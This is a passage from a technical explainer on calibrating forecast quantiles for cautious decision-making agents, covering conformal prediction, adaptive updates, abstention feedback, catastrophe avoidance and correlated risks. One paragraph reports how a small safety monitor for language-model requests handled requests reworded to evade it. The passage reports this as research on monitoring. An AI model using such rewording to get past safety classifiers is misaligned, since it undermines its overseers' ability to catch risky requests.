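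Wrong quantiles also affect a fixed-level agent, because it favours actions whose low quantile is high, and some of those quantiles are high by mistake. In general, the option with the best noisy estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, an effect Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. At least the fixed-level agent doesn't switch to a less cautious quantile when the spread is narrow.

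### Errors that cancel in the average

Time-series foundation models are large forecasting models trained on many kinds of series, such as traffic, sales and weather. They can forecast a new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations. For each of the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, the researchers compared how often outcomes fell below the forecast quantile with how often they should have. They made this comparison over all forecasts together, separately for each step ahead, and separately for each step among forecasts with similar predicted values. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for seven of the models.

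| Model | All forecasts together | By step ahead | By step and predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% ranges contained only 40% of outcomes. For the better models, the gap roughly doubles from the first column to the last, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Part of the gap in the last column is noise from small groups. Correcting for that noise leaves between a quarter and a little over half of the rise from the second column to the last.

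One of the researchers' examples shows how this could mislead an agent. On hourly air pollution data, a smaller Moirai model had an average gap of only 1.5 points. But outcomes fell below the 10% quantile 2% of the time in the fifth of forecasts where that quantile was lowest, and 26% of the time in the fifth where it was highest, so the model's low forecasts were too low and its high ones too high. If these had been forecasts of gains, an agent that acted when the 10% quantile was high enough would have acted mostly where outcomes fell below it most often. The same pattern appeared in all seven pairs of model and dataset that the researchers listed, though they chose these pairs to illustrate it.

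#### What recalibration leaves behind

The standard repair is to relabel the quantiles. If 12% of past outcomes fell below the stated 5% quantile, it becomes the 12% quantile. The researchers fitted this correction to the earliest fifth of each dataset and tested it on the rest. It worked well in some cases. Chronos-2's 90% ranges for daily traffic in Seattle covered 77% of outcomes before the correction and 91% after it. Across models, the correction cut the gap by 37% when measured over all forecasts, but by only 19% when measured by step and 15% when measured by step and predicted value.

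A single correction moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can't fix ranges that are too wide in some cases and too narrow in others. Suppose 90% ranges cover 95% of outcomes in one kind of case and 75% in another, equally common kind, and errors follow a bell curve. Widening every range by about 17% brings average coverage to 90%, but coverage in the first kind rises to 98%, further from 90% than before, and coverage in the second reaches only 82%.

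The researchers also prove that removing the average error can make the error by predicted value almost 50 points worse. In their example, a forecaster gives a median of 0 for two equally common kinds of case. Every outcome of the first kind is below 0, and nearly every outcome of the second kind is above it. Slightly more than half of all outcomes are below the median, so the average error is tiny. To remove it, the correction has to replace the median with a lower quantile, such as the 25% quantile, which is −1 for the first kind and −0.5 for the second. All outcomes of the first kind are still below the new value, and none of the second kind are. The average error is now zero, but the two kinds have different forecasts, so grouping cases by forecast shows an error of 50 points in each group, where before there was almost none.

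In this construction, the errors within each kind existed before recalibration, which mostly exposes them. Recalibration can also make errors worse. For the smaller Moirai model on hourly Seattle traffic, errors of up to 38 points at particular hours cancelled out to an average gap of 0.8 points. Recalibration raised the gap by step on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

### Coverage as conditions change

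All of this can happen even when new cases resemble old ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of producing 95% ranges on seven engineering datasets, with three levels of shift between training and test data. With no shift, the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data. In the mild shift, they usually covered the same conditions but in different proportions. In the severe shift, five datasets required forecasts beyond the training range. For example, methods trained on a power plant's cooler hours had to forecast its output in the hottest quarter of hours. The other two datasets introduced a new engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

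| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Network with random dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Boosted trees, bell-shaped forecast | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Random-forest quantiles | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% |
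| Boosted-tree quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal, boosted-tree quantiles | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of cases answered |

Under the severe shift, the 11 methods that always give a range covered between 40% and 75% of outcomes. The weighted method did better because it gave no finite range for 85% of cases. But on the concrete-strength data, it gave finite ranges for only 3% of cases, and even those covered 67% of outcomes. The other methods showed no reliable ranking, though seven datasets are too few to rule one out.

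An agent that sets its caution by width relies on wider ranges going with larger errors. The ensemble's ranges still did this under the severe shift, where the median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65, although coverage was only 60%. An agent using such an ensemble could still hand over its riskiest cases first, but its 5% quantile would be far too optimistic. This fits the earlier truck experiment, in which disagreement between networks signalled unusually fast cars.

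For the two tree-based quantile methods, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, and for constant-width ranges it was necessarily about zero. A tree model gives the same forecast for any input beyond its training range. On the building data, tree methods trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted an average heating load of 22.8 at 40% glazing, when the actual average was 25.4, and their ranges covered 2% to 4% of outcomes. An agent could not have detected this failure from the width of those ranges, whatever threshold it used.

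A Gaussian process gives wider forecast intervals away from its training data, but how much wider depends on a modelling choice, and you can't tell from the training data which choice is right. On ship-engine data, the intervals from the default choice covered every outcome but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Switching to the choice that did best on the training data lowered coverage to 80%. On the building data, a similar switch raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

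The forecasts for the winter sensor failed with little sign of trouble in the inputs. At most 1.6% of winter readings fell outside the training range on any single input, but the relation between the sensor's signal and the true pollution level had changed. In held-out hours from before December, the intervals from four methods covered 93% to 97% of outcomes. From December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals covered 69% to 74%.

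Poor calibration data can have the same effect even without a shift. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on readings from engines that the model had already trained on, conformal ranges for new engines became 10% to 30% narrower. Average coverage fell by up to 6 points, and coverage in the worst group fell by up to 12.

### Why the tail is hardest

A cautious agent relies on the part of the forecast that has the least data behind it. In 1,000 past outcomes, about 500 lie below the median but only about 10 below the 1% quantile. For a large sample of n outcomes, the typical error in an estimated α-quantile is

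√(α × (1 − α) / n) / (probability density at that quantile).

With 1,000 samples from a normal distribution, the standard error of an estimated quantile is 0.04 standard deviations at the median, 0.07 at the 5% quantile and 0.12 at the 1% quantile. So lowering α to make the agent safer also makes its score less accurate. CVaR averages the outcomes beyond the quantile, where data are even scarcer.

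In the time-series results, by contrast, Chronos-2's average gap by step was smaller at more extreme quantiles, falling from 5.8 points at the 10% level to 3.3 at 5% and 1.0 at 1%. But an error of 1 point at the 1% level can mean that outcomes fall below the quantile twice as often as stated. Sundial's gap at the 1% level was 15.4 points, so roughly 15% of outcomes fell below its 1% quantile.

Random estimation errors also make tail risk look too small on average, even if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. Suppose an estimated 5% quantile is equally likely to be half a standard deviation too high or too low. Outcomes fall below it 12.6% of the time when it is too high and 1.6% when it is too low, an average of 7.1%. The errors don't cancel because outcomes become more common towards the centre of the distribution.

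Pitera and Schmidt (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of risk*, measured this effect on 4,000 daily returns of the NASDAQ-100 share index. They estimated the 5% quantile from each block of 50 days and counted how often returns in the next block fell below it. The rate was 6.1% when they fitted a bell curve and 6.9% when they used the sample quantile. On simulated data that did follow a bell curve, the rates were 5.6% and 6.4%, so a wrong model explains only part of the excess. The problem grows fastest in the far tail when there is less data. If an agent fits a bell curve to ten outcomes, new outcomes fall below its 5% quantile about 8% of the time and below its 1% quantile about 3% of the time. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) found that estimates understate risk more when extreme outcomes are more common than under a bell curve, when samples are small, and when the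 variance changes over time.

### Risk that a check of one decision misses

Even someone who knew the true distribution could underestimate the risk of an agent that learns from data. The usual check measures how bad outcomes could be with the agent's learned decision held fixed, so it leaves out the risk that the agent learned from an unlucky sample.

*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) gives a small example, scaled here to dollars. One action always loses $100. Another loses $200 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. Each loses an average of $100 in the worst half of outcomes, so the two are equally risky at α = 0.5. An agent looks at one past outcome of the second action and picks the first action if that outcome was a loss, and the second otherwise. Whichever action it picks, the check gives an average loss of $100 in the worst half. Over many deployments,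 though, the agent loses $200 in 3/16 of cases, $100 in 4/16 and nothing in the rest, so its average loss in the worst half is $125.

The gap can be much larger. In another of their examples, again scaled to dollars, a seller buys units at $0.50, sells them at $1, and faces demand that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. At α = 0.1, the best order is 50 units, which earns $12.50 on average in the worst tenth of outcomes. A seller who learns the order from 110 past demands would earn about $10.20 by the usual check, averaged over samples, but only about $2.70 in the worst tenth of all deployments taken together. With 6,430 past demands, the figures are about $12.50 and $11.10.

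Across their numerical examples, this missed risk made up 74% to 97% of regret, the learned policy's shortfall against a seller who knows the distribution. These are shares of the shortfall, not of the total risk, so they don't imply that true risk is several times the estimate. The shortfall can still be large. In their newsvendor paper, Besbes and Rieger calculate the worst case for a shortage cost of $9 per unit, a surplus cost of $1 per unit and α = 0.05. If demand is at most 100 units, a seller who orders the sample quantile can fall short by $580 after 100 past demands and $174 after 10,000. Ignoring the data and always ordering 100 units limits the shortfall to $100. An operator with a single deployment and a settled decision can reasonably ignore the missed risk.

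### Too bold or too timid

An agent can be too bold because its forecast ranges are too narrow or because they are centred too high. The opposite errors make it too timid. Counting how many outcomes fall below the range and how many fall above it helps show whether the width or the centre is wrong. The table assumes a bell curve and an agent that acts when its 5% quantile is positive.

| Forecast error | Outcomes below 5% quantile | Outcomes above 95% quantile | Agent |
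|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | as intended |
| Half the true standard deviation | 21% | 21% | too bold |
| Twice the true standard deviation | 0.05% | 0.05% | too timid |
| Centre one standard deviation too high | 26% | 0.4% | too bold |
| Centre one standard deviation too low | 0.4% | 26% | too timid |

An operator can detect boldness from the agent's own results, because losses occur more often than its stated risk level allows. Large errors can be found quickly. Among 50 independent outcomes, six or more fall below the 5% quantile about 4% of the time if the quantile is correct, but about 95% of the time if the forecast has half the true standard deviation. Small errors in the far tail take much longer to find. An operator needs roughly 1,000 outcomes to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one, and one of the failures in the meantime may be the disaster that the risk level was meant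 to prevent. The operator should also calculate a separate failure rate for the cases in which the agent acted, since that rate can be far too high even when the overall rate is right.

Too much caution is harder to detect, because when an agent abstains, it often never learns what would have happened if it had acted. A battery's operator can check every price forecast, because electricity prices are published whether or not the battery trades. But a company that turns down a supplier doesn't find out how the supplier would have performed. In cases like this, the signs of too much caution are indirect: the agent abstains most of the time, or reviewers approve nearly everything it passes to them and those actions turn out well.

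Overestimating the spread can be just as expensive as underestimating it. If demand has a true standard deviation of 40 but the newsvendor forecasts 80, the order rises from 151 to 203 and the expected cost from $70 to $103, compared with $89 for a forecast of 20. The same method can also err in both directions. The conformal Gaussian process that averaged 75% coverage under severe shift covered every outcome on the concrete data but only 32% on the yacht data, so an agent relying on it could be too cautious on one task and not nearly cautious enough on another.

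## Can the rule be corrected while the agent is in use?

The rule can be corrected while the agent is in use if the agent finds out how its decisions turn out. An operator can correct the forecast quantiles and keep the decision rule, or keep the quantiles and make the agent more or less cautious according to its losses. Either method can keep the average failure rate or average loss near a target, even with poor forecasts, but neither can guarantee the result in an individual case, and both give little protection against a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

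### Widening the ranges by past errors

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, widen or narrow a forecaster's ranges by an amount that depends on its past errors. Suppose a forecaster gives the 10% and 90% quantiles of an agent's gains, so that 80% of outcomes should fall between them. The agent has nine past cases on which the forecaster did not train, in dollars:

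| Case | Forecast range | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 40 | 25 | −15 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 | 38 | 8 |
| 3 | −20 to 60 | 15 | −35 |
| 4 | 5 to 25 | −7 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 to 50 | 44 | −6 |
| 6 | 20 to 40 | 22 | −2 |
| 7 | −10 to 30 | 10 | −20 |
| 8 | 15 to 35 | 40 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 to 50 | −10 | 20 |

The ranges caught only five of the nine outcomes. The correction works as follows:

1. The agent gives each case a score, the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range. If the outcome fell inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
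2. It multiplies the target coverage by the number of cases plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. It takes the eighth smallest score, which is 12.
4. It lowers the bottom of every new range by 12 and raises the top by 12.

A new forecast of $10 to $60 becomes −$2 to $72. An agent that acts only when the low quantile is positive would act on the original forecast but abstain on the corrected one.

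If the new case resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It therefore falls at or below the eighth smallest past score at least 80% of the time. This holds however bad the forecaster is, though a bad forecaster will have wide ranges.

The 80% is an average over both new cases and possible sets of past cases. With only nine past cases, about one set in fourteen would leave the true coverage below 60%. With 999, the true coverage would typically be within about 1.3 points of the target.

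The guarantee also covers both ends of the range together, so all the misses could fall below it. An agent that acts on the low quantile needs a separate correction for that end, which Romano and colleagues also provide. In the example's nine cases, the largest shortfall below a range was $20, in case 9. Lowering the bottom of each range by $20 keeps the chance of falling below it at or below 10%. Correcting a 5% quantile this way takes at least 19 cases, and a 1% quantile takes at least 99. With fewer, the corrected quantile is minus infinity and the agent never acts.

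### No guarantee for the individual case

Average coverage can hide failures in particular kinds of case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. When inputs vary continuously, the agent has almost certainly never seen exactly the same case before, and outcomes could behave differently at that one point. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that a method with this guarantee would have to include every conceivable outcome in its range with at least the stated probability. For example, a 90% range for tomorrow's gain would have to include a loss of a trillion dollars at least nine times in ten.

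Barber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, is nearly as hard to achieve. A crude solution is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5% of it. The researchers prove that no method does essentially better. Coverage is easier to guarantee for a limited list of groups, such as cases similar to the one at hand, or, given enough data, under the assumption that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs.

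An agent's forecast ranges can contain the true value at the stated rate across all cases, yet miss more often in the cases where the agent chooses to act. The operator should therefore calibrate the agent's ranges on the kind of case in which it would act.

### When the mix of cases changes

The correction can still work if the agent meets the same kinds of cases in different proportions. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that gives more weight to past cases of kinds that have become more common.

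Suppose a delivery agent has 1,000 past orders, 100 of them from winter, and now works only in winter. Each winter order gets a weight of 10 and the others get 0. The effective number of past cases is the total divided by the average squared weight, which is 10 here, so the agent effectively has 100 cases. If only 10 of the orders were from winter, the agent would have too few cases to correct a 5% quantile, and the corrected range would be infinite.

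Isaev and colleagues prove that this loss of data is unavoidable in problems structured like the example. The worst-case error in coverage shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the effective number of cases, however the agent chooses its correction. If the agent needed a separate correction for each of 25 kinds of winter delivery, it would have about four cases per kind.

In their simulation, the unweighted correction covered too few outcomes after the shift, while the weighted correction's coverage was consistent with its target. But the weighted method requires knowing exactly how much more common each kind of case has become, and it assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes. That assumption did not hold for the air-quality sensor that failed in its first winter. A single correction also can't fix a forecaster that assumes the wrong shape of relationship.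 When a forecaster used straight-line quantiles for a curved relationship, its errors stopped falling however much training data it had.

### Changing the level after each miss

If nobody knows how conditions have changed, the agent can correct itself from its recent misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the level α, the share of outcomes that the range is meant to miss:

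next α = current α + γ × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, six rounds might go like this:

| Round | α | Result | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | inside | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | outside | 6.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | outside | 1.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | inside | 2.0% |
| 5 | 2.0% | outside | −2.5% |
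| 6 | −2.5% | inside (infinite range) | −2.0% |

Each miss lowers α by as much as nine hits raise it. When α is negative, the range is infinite, so the outcome can't miss and α must rise. In the example, the range stays infinite for five rounds, during which an agent that needs a positive low quantile can't act. When α is above 100%, the range is empty, so every outcome misses and α must fall. Because α can't keep moving in either direction, the agent ends up with about one miss for every nine hits, regardless of the data.

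Starting from 10%, the gap between the actual and target miss rates after T rounds is at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γ × T).

With a step of 0.05, the share of outcomes that fall outside the ranges is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target over the first 1,000 rounds. With 0.005, the step that Gibbs and Candès used, the margin is 18 points over 1,000 rounds and 1.8 over 10,000. A larger step corrects faster but makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow.

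In tests on the volatility of 12 stocks, the adaptive method did well on all of them, while the fixed level clearly failed on at least four. Ranges with a fixed level failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the one for stable conditions because it covers only the average over the whole stream. An agent that gave an infinite range 90% of the time and an empty range otherwise would satisfy a 90% guarantee.

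### Adjusting caution from losses

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update directly to the agent's decisions. The agent has a caution parameter λ, and in their basic version a higher λ makes it bolder. After each decision,

next λ = current λ + η × (ε − loss),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, ε is the acceptable average loss and η is the step size.

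Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to λ dollars on one order, and λ starts at 500. The loss is the share of the order's money that the agent wastes, ε is 5% and η is 100. An order that wastes nothing raises the limit by $5, one that wastes half its money lowers it by $45, and one that wastes all of it lowers it by $95.

After t decisions, the average loss is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K) / t.

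Here λ₁ is the starting value and λ_safe is a value low enough to keep the average loss within ε over K steps. A limit of zero keeps the loss within ε from the first step, so K is 1 and the bound is 5% + 6/t, which is 11% after 100 orders and 5.6% after 1,000. Adding up the updates shows that the total loss exceeds ε × t only by the fall in λ divided by η, and λ can't fall far below the safe value because losses there are low.

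The bound holds for any forecasts and any data, provided that losses have a known maximum, some setting makes the agent safe within a known number of steps, and the agent learns its loss after each decision. The steps are needed because even a very cautious robot can't change course instantly. An agent with useless forecasts may meet its target by doing very little, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve much.

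An agent that sets its caution from the spread can hold back before anything goes wrong, but only if the spread is a good warning sign. A controller of this kind doesn't depend on this, but it becomes more careful only after a loss. The controller also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect results, such as where a distant pedestrian will walk.

#### Three simulations

In one test, a simulated robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians taken from recorded video. The controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. An alternative planner used adaptive conformal inference to correct its prediction ranges for the pedestrians and steered the robot around those ranges.

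| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Avoids prediction ranges (three step sizes) | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | yes, all three |
| Controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | no |
| Controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | no |
| Always very cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | no |

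The planner that avoided prediction ranges widened them after any wrong forecast, even one about a distant pedestrian, and this often left the robot with nowhere to go. In some of its collisions, people walked into the stationary robot. The controller did better, but the test covered only one scene, with one start and one goal. At η = 50, the robot still hit someone, although its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target.

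In another test, the controller set the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot arm would drop at most 5% of items. Over 1,000 simulated runs, it matched a rule that was given the right speed in advance. Two standard learning algorithms exceeded the limit.

The last test connects the controller to the quantile rule. A trading agent forecasts a range for the next hour's return. It buys if the whole range is above zero, sells short if the whole range is below zero, and otherwise abstains. This applies the low-quantile rule in both directions, with the controller setting the quantile level from past losses. The agent kept its losses at the chosen limit of 25% a year whether the forecast was useful or misleading. With the useful forecast, only an agent that traded on every forecast earned more, and that agent broke the limit. Aiming for 90% coverage instead made the agent so cautious that its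 losses were far below the limit and it missed much of the gain.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a way to choose λ before the agent starts work. With 100 past cases and an ε of 5%, the agent would use the boldest setting whose average loss on those cases was at most 4.05%. This requires knowing the loss each past case would have produced at other settings, which ordinary records often don't include.

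### Certifying a limit on CVaR

Two agents can have the same average loss even if one occasionally loses far more. The CVaR method from Farzaneh and Simeone is applied before the agent starts work and limits the average of the worst losses instead. It met its target in all 500 trials of the Munich simulation.

The method rests on another way to write CVaR. For losses, CVaR at level α is the lowest value, over all possible reserves t, of

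t + (1/α) × the average amount by which losses exceed t.

For the ten gains at the start, with α = 0.2, the best reserve is $50. Only the $200 loss exceeds it, by $150, so the average excess is $15 and the result is 50 + 5 × 15 = $125, the same CVaR as before with the sign reversed. The method then has four steps:

1. For each reserve on a list, the agent uses its forecast to find the action with the lowest expected excess in each past case.
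2. It calculates the actual excess from the known outcome, multiplies it by 1/α, and averages this penalty over the past cases.
3. It adds the reserve and an allowance for bad luck in the sample.
4. It uses the reserve with the lowest total, provided that total is within the target. If no reserve qualifies, the method certifies nothing.

The allowance is

B × √(ln(number of reserves / δ) / (2n)),

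where B is the largest possible penalty, n is the number of past cases and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. A bad forecast raises the totals but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

For losses between 0 and 1, B can be as large as 1/α. With the settings of the Munich test (12,000 past cases, 30 reserves, α = 0.2 and δ = 5%), the allowance would be about 0.08, against a target of 0.25. At α = 0.05 it would be 0.33, which is more than the target, and bringing it back to 0.08 would take 192,000 cases. Focusing on a more extreme tail, with a smaller α, therefore reduces what the agent can certify from the same records.

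The same steps can limit other measures, including mean–variance risk, by using a different penalty, as long as that penalty has a known maximum. The certificate assumes that past and new cases come independently from the same conditions, so it no longer holds when conditions change.

### What the agent learns when it holds back

An agent that abstains may never learn what acting would have brought, which is awkward for any method that learns from outcomes.

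The conformal controller still meets its bound, because abstaining has a known loss of zero. But each abstention makes the agent bolder, even though it has learned nothing. Suppose every order the purchasing agent could place would be worthless. It would abstain for about 19 rounds, try again, lose the money and abstain again. Its average loss over all rounds would stay near the promised 5%, even though every order it placed failed.

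Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, therefore limit the share of errors among the questions that an agent actually answers. Their method, ExAUL, is for a language model whose users say only whether an answer was right. The model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the method learns which threshold to use:

1. It gives every threshold on a fine grid a weight and draws one at random, favouring those with high weights.
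2. If the model's confidence reaches the threshold, the model answers and the user marks the answer right or wrong. Every threshold at or below that confidence would have led to the same answer, so the mark applies to all of them.
3. If the model abstains, every threshold above its confidence would also have led it to abstain, so the method knows the loss for all of those. It learns nothing about the lower thresholds.
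4. It divides each known loss by roughly the probability of having learned it. If the model answers such questions only one time in ten, each mark counts about ten times.
5. It reduces the weights of thresholds with high losses.

A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer almost 1, and an abstention slightly more than the target error rate. With a 5% target and 30,000 questions, answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining when the chance of being wrong is below about 5.6%. Because every abstention adds to the loss, thresholds that lead to constant abstention lose weight and the agent keeps testing lower ones. It can learn whether a lower threshold is justified only by answering some questions.

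Lee and colleagues prove that the excess errors shrink at the same rate as if the agent saw the right answer every time, even if an adversary picks the questions. But the guarantee is loose at first. With a 5% target, 1,000 thresholds and a model that answers half of 30,000 questions, the upper bound on the error rate is about 19%, at 95% confidence. After 3 million questions, the bound would be about 6.4%.

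In practice the method did much better than this. The tests mixed easier questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions, and the target error rate was 10%. The table gives the error rate among answered questions after 60,000 questions, with the mix held constant.

| Share of harder questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
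| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% |

The overall rate combines two sets with very different results. Of the questions they answered, the models got 16% to 21% wrong in the harder set and 5% to 7% wrong in the easier one. The method uses one threshold for all questions, so it can't be stricter with harder ones unless the model's confidence is already lower on them.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, also with a 10% target, the error rate fell to about 11%, compared with 19% for a model that always answered. When another model chose questions intended to make the method fail, its error rate stayed below a 20% target. A smaller model graded the answers in the question-answering tests and agreed with human judges about 92% of the time, so the measured error rates are approximate.

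#### Learning only by asking

Some agents have the opposite problem. They learn the right answer only when they hand a case over, because nobody checks what they do alone. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, solve this by having the agent hand over cases at random, each with probability 1/∛T in a stream of T cases. Each answer shows how every threshold would have done on that case. They prove that a cleverer way of choosing which cases to hand over can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

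One test of the method used a small monitor that sorts requests to a language model into 14 classes, one safe and 13 risky. The monitor correctly classified 79% of ordinary requests and 59% of requests that users had reworded to evade it. With 64 thresholds and a coverage setting of 75%, the method's shortlists included the right class for 72% of the reworded requests and contained about three classes on average. Adaptive conformal inference achieved the same coverage with somewhat shorter lists, but it used every correct label, while the new method used only about 5% of them.

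Its guarantee is also loose. With the 8,584 ordinary requests and 32 thresholds, it guarantees only that coverage will be no more than 23 points below the setting. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 840,000 requests.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which the agent learns the right answer only if that answer is on its shortlist.

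When an agent has several actions to choose from, the operator can also set how willing the agent is to try uncertain ones. *Conformal Bandits* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) scores each action by a weighted average of the two ends of its forecast range. A range of −$50 to $150 scores −50 if only the lower end counts and 50 if both ends have equal weight. If the upper end has no weight, being cautious can keep the agent cautious, as happened in some of ARA's training runs.

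### Disasters that have not happened yet

Trying an action to see what happens is acceptable when answering trivia questions but not when deleting databases. Suppose an agent tidies servers, and the worst possible loss is the $500,000 database from earlier. An operator who accepts an average loss of $10 per task sets ε to 0.00002. Over a million tasks, that target allows 20 deletions. Even for a single task, the controller's bound doesn't rule out a deletion, because K is at least 1, so the limit on total loss always allows one loss of the maximum size.

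The controller also has almost nothing to learn from. It makes the agent slightly less cautious after every task in which nothing goes wrong, and the deletion may be the first sign that the agent is not cautious enough.

Past records help only if they are very long. Reviewing the server task was worthwhile when the chance of deletion exceeded 0.004%. Correcting a quantile at that level takes at least 24,999 past cases. The operator would need about 75,000 independent tasks without a deletion to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.004%.

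Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees for learning algorithms assume the agent can recover from any mistake. They judge an agent by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, their algorithm asks less and less often as the rounds increase, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

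*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea: the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones where it has already asked for help, and asks otherwise. The paper's standard is much stricter than a limit on average loss, because the total extra risk over all rounds has to shrink towards zero. An extra risk of 0.1% per round is small as an average, but over 10,000 rounds it makes a catastrophe almost certain.

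The agent needs the mentor because it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It decides whether to ask based on how unfamiliar the situation is, so a narrow forecast would not lead it to act alone in an unfamiliar situation.

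## What changes when the agent makes many decisions in a row?

A rule that suits a single decision can be too bold over many decisions, because small chances of harm add up, or too cautious, because gains and losses partly cancel. The agent should therefore apply its risk level to the result its owner cares about, which is often the result of a whole day or project.

### Risks that add up and gains that even out

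Suppose an agent makes twenty independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of a bad outcome. The chance that all twenty go well is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one bad outcome is 64%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the agent has to limit the risk of each decision to about 0.26%. This limit is much harder to check, because correcting a 0.26% quantile from past errors takes nearly 400 cases, compared with 19 for a 5% quantile.

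Suppose an agent faces twenty independent decisions, and the gain from each follows a bell curve with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $10. The 5% quantile of each gain is about −$6, so an agent that acts only when this quantile is positive refuses all twenty. Yet the total gain from all twenty has an average of $200 and a standard deviation of only about $45, because the standard deviation of an independent sum grows with the square root of the number of gains. The 5% quantile of the total is about $126. Even the total of three such gains has a 5% quantile just above zero.

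Each of the twenty expected gains has a 16% chance of turning out to be a loss, so the chance of at least one loss is 97%. This hardly matters to a battery operator who can make up for a bad day later in the week, but it matters a great deal if any single loss would end the project.

### Shared causes

An agent's decisions are rarely independent. If they all rely on the same forecaster or the same outdated price list, they tend to go wrong together. For the twenty gains, correlation leaves the average total at $200 but widens the spread of possible totals.

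| Correlation between any two gains | Standard deviation of the total | 5% quantile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 | $126 |
| 0.2 | $98 | $39 |
| 0.5 | $145 | −$38 |
| 1 | $200 | −$129 |

At a correlation of about a third, the benefit of pooling is no longer enough to make the 5% quantile positive.

For the same average chance of a bad outcome, a shared cause makes a run of decisions less likely to include any bad outcomes but more likely to include several. Suppose a hidden fault affects 10% of runs and raises the chance of a bad outcome per decision from 2% to 32%, so the average chance is 5%. In a run of twenty decisions, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 40%, compared with 64% if each decision had an independent 5% chance. The chance of five or more is 8%, compared with 0.3%.

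The agent needs a joint forecast, or at least an estimate of how strongly the outcomes are correlated. Twenty separate forecasts don't contain this information, however well calibrated they are.

### Scoring each step or the whole run

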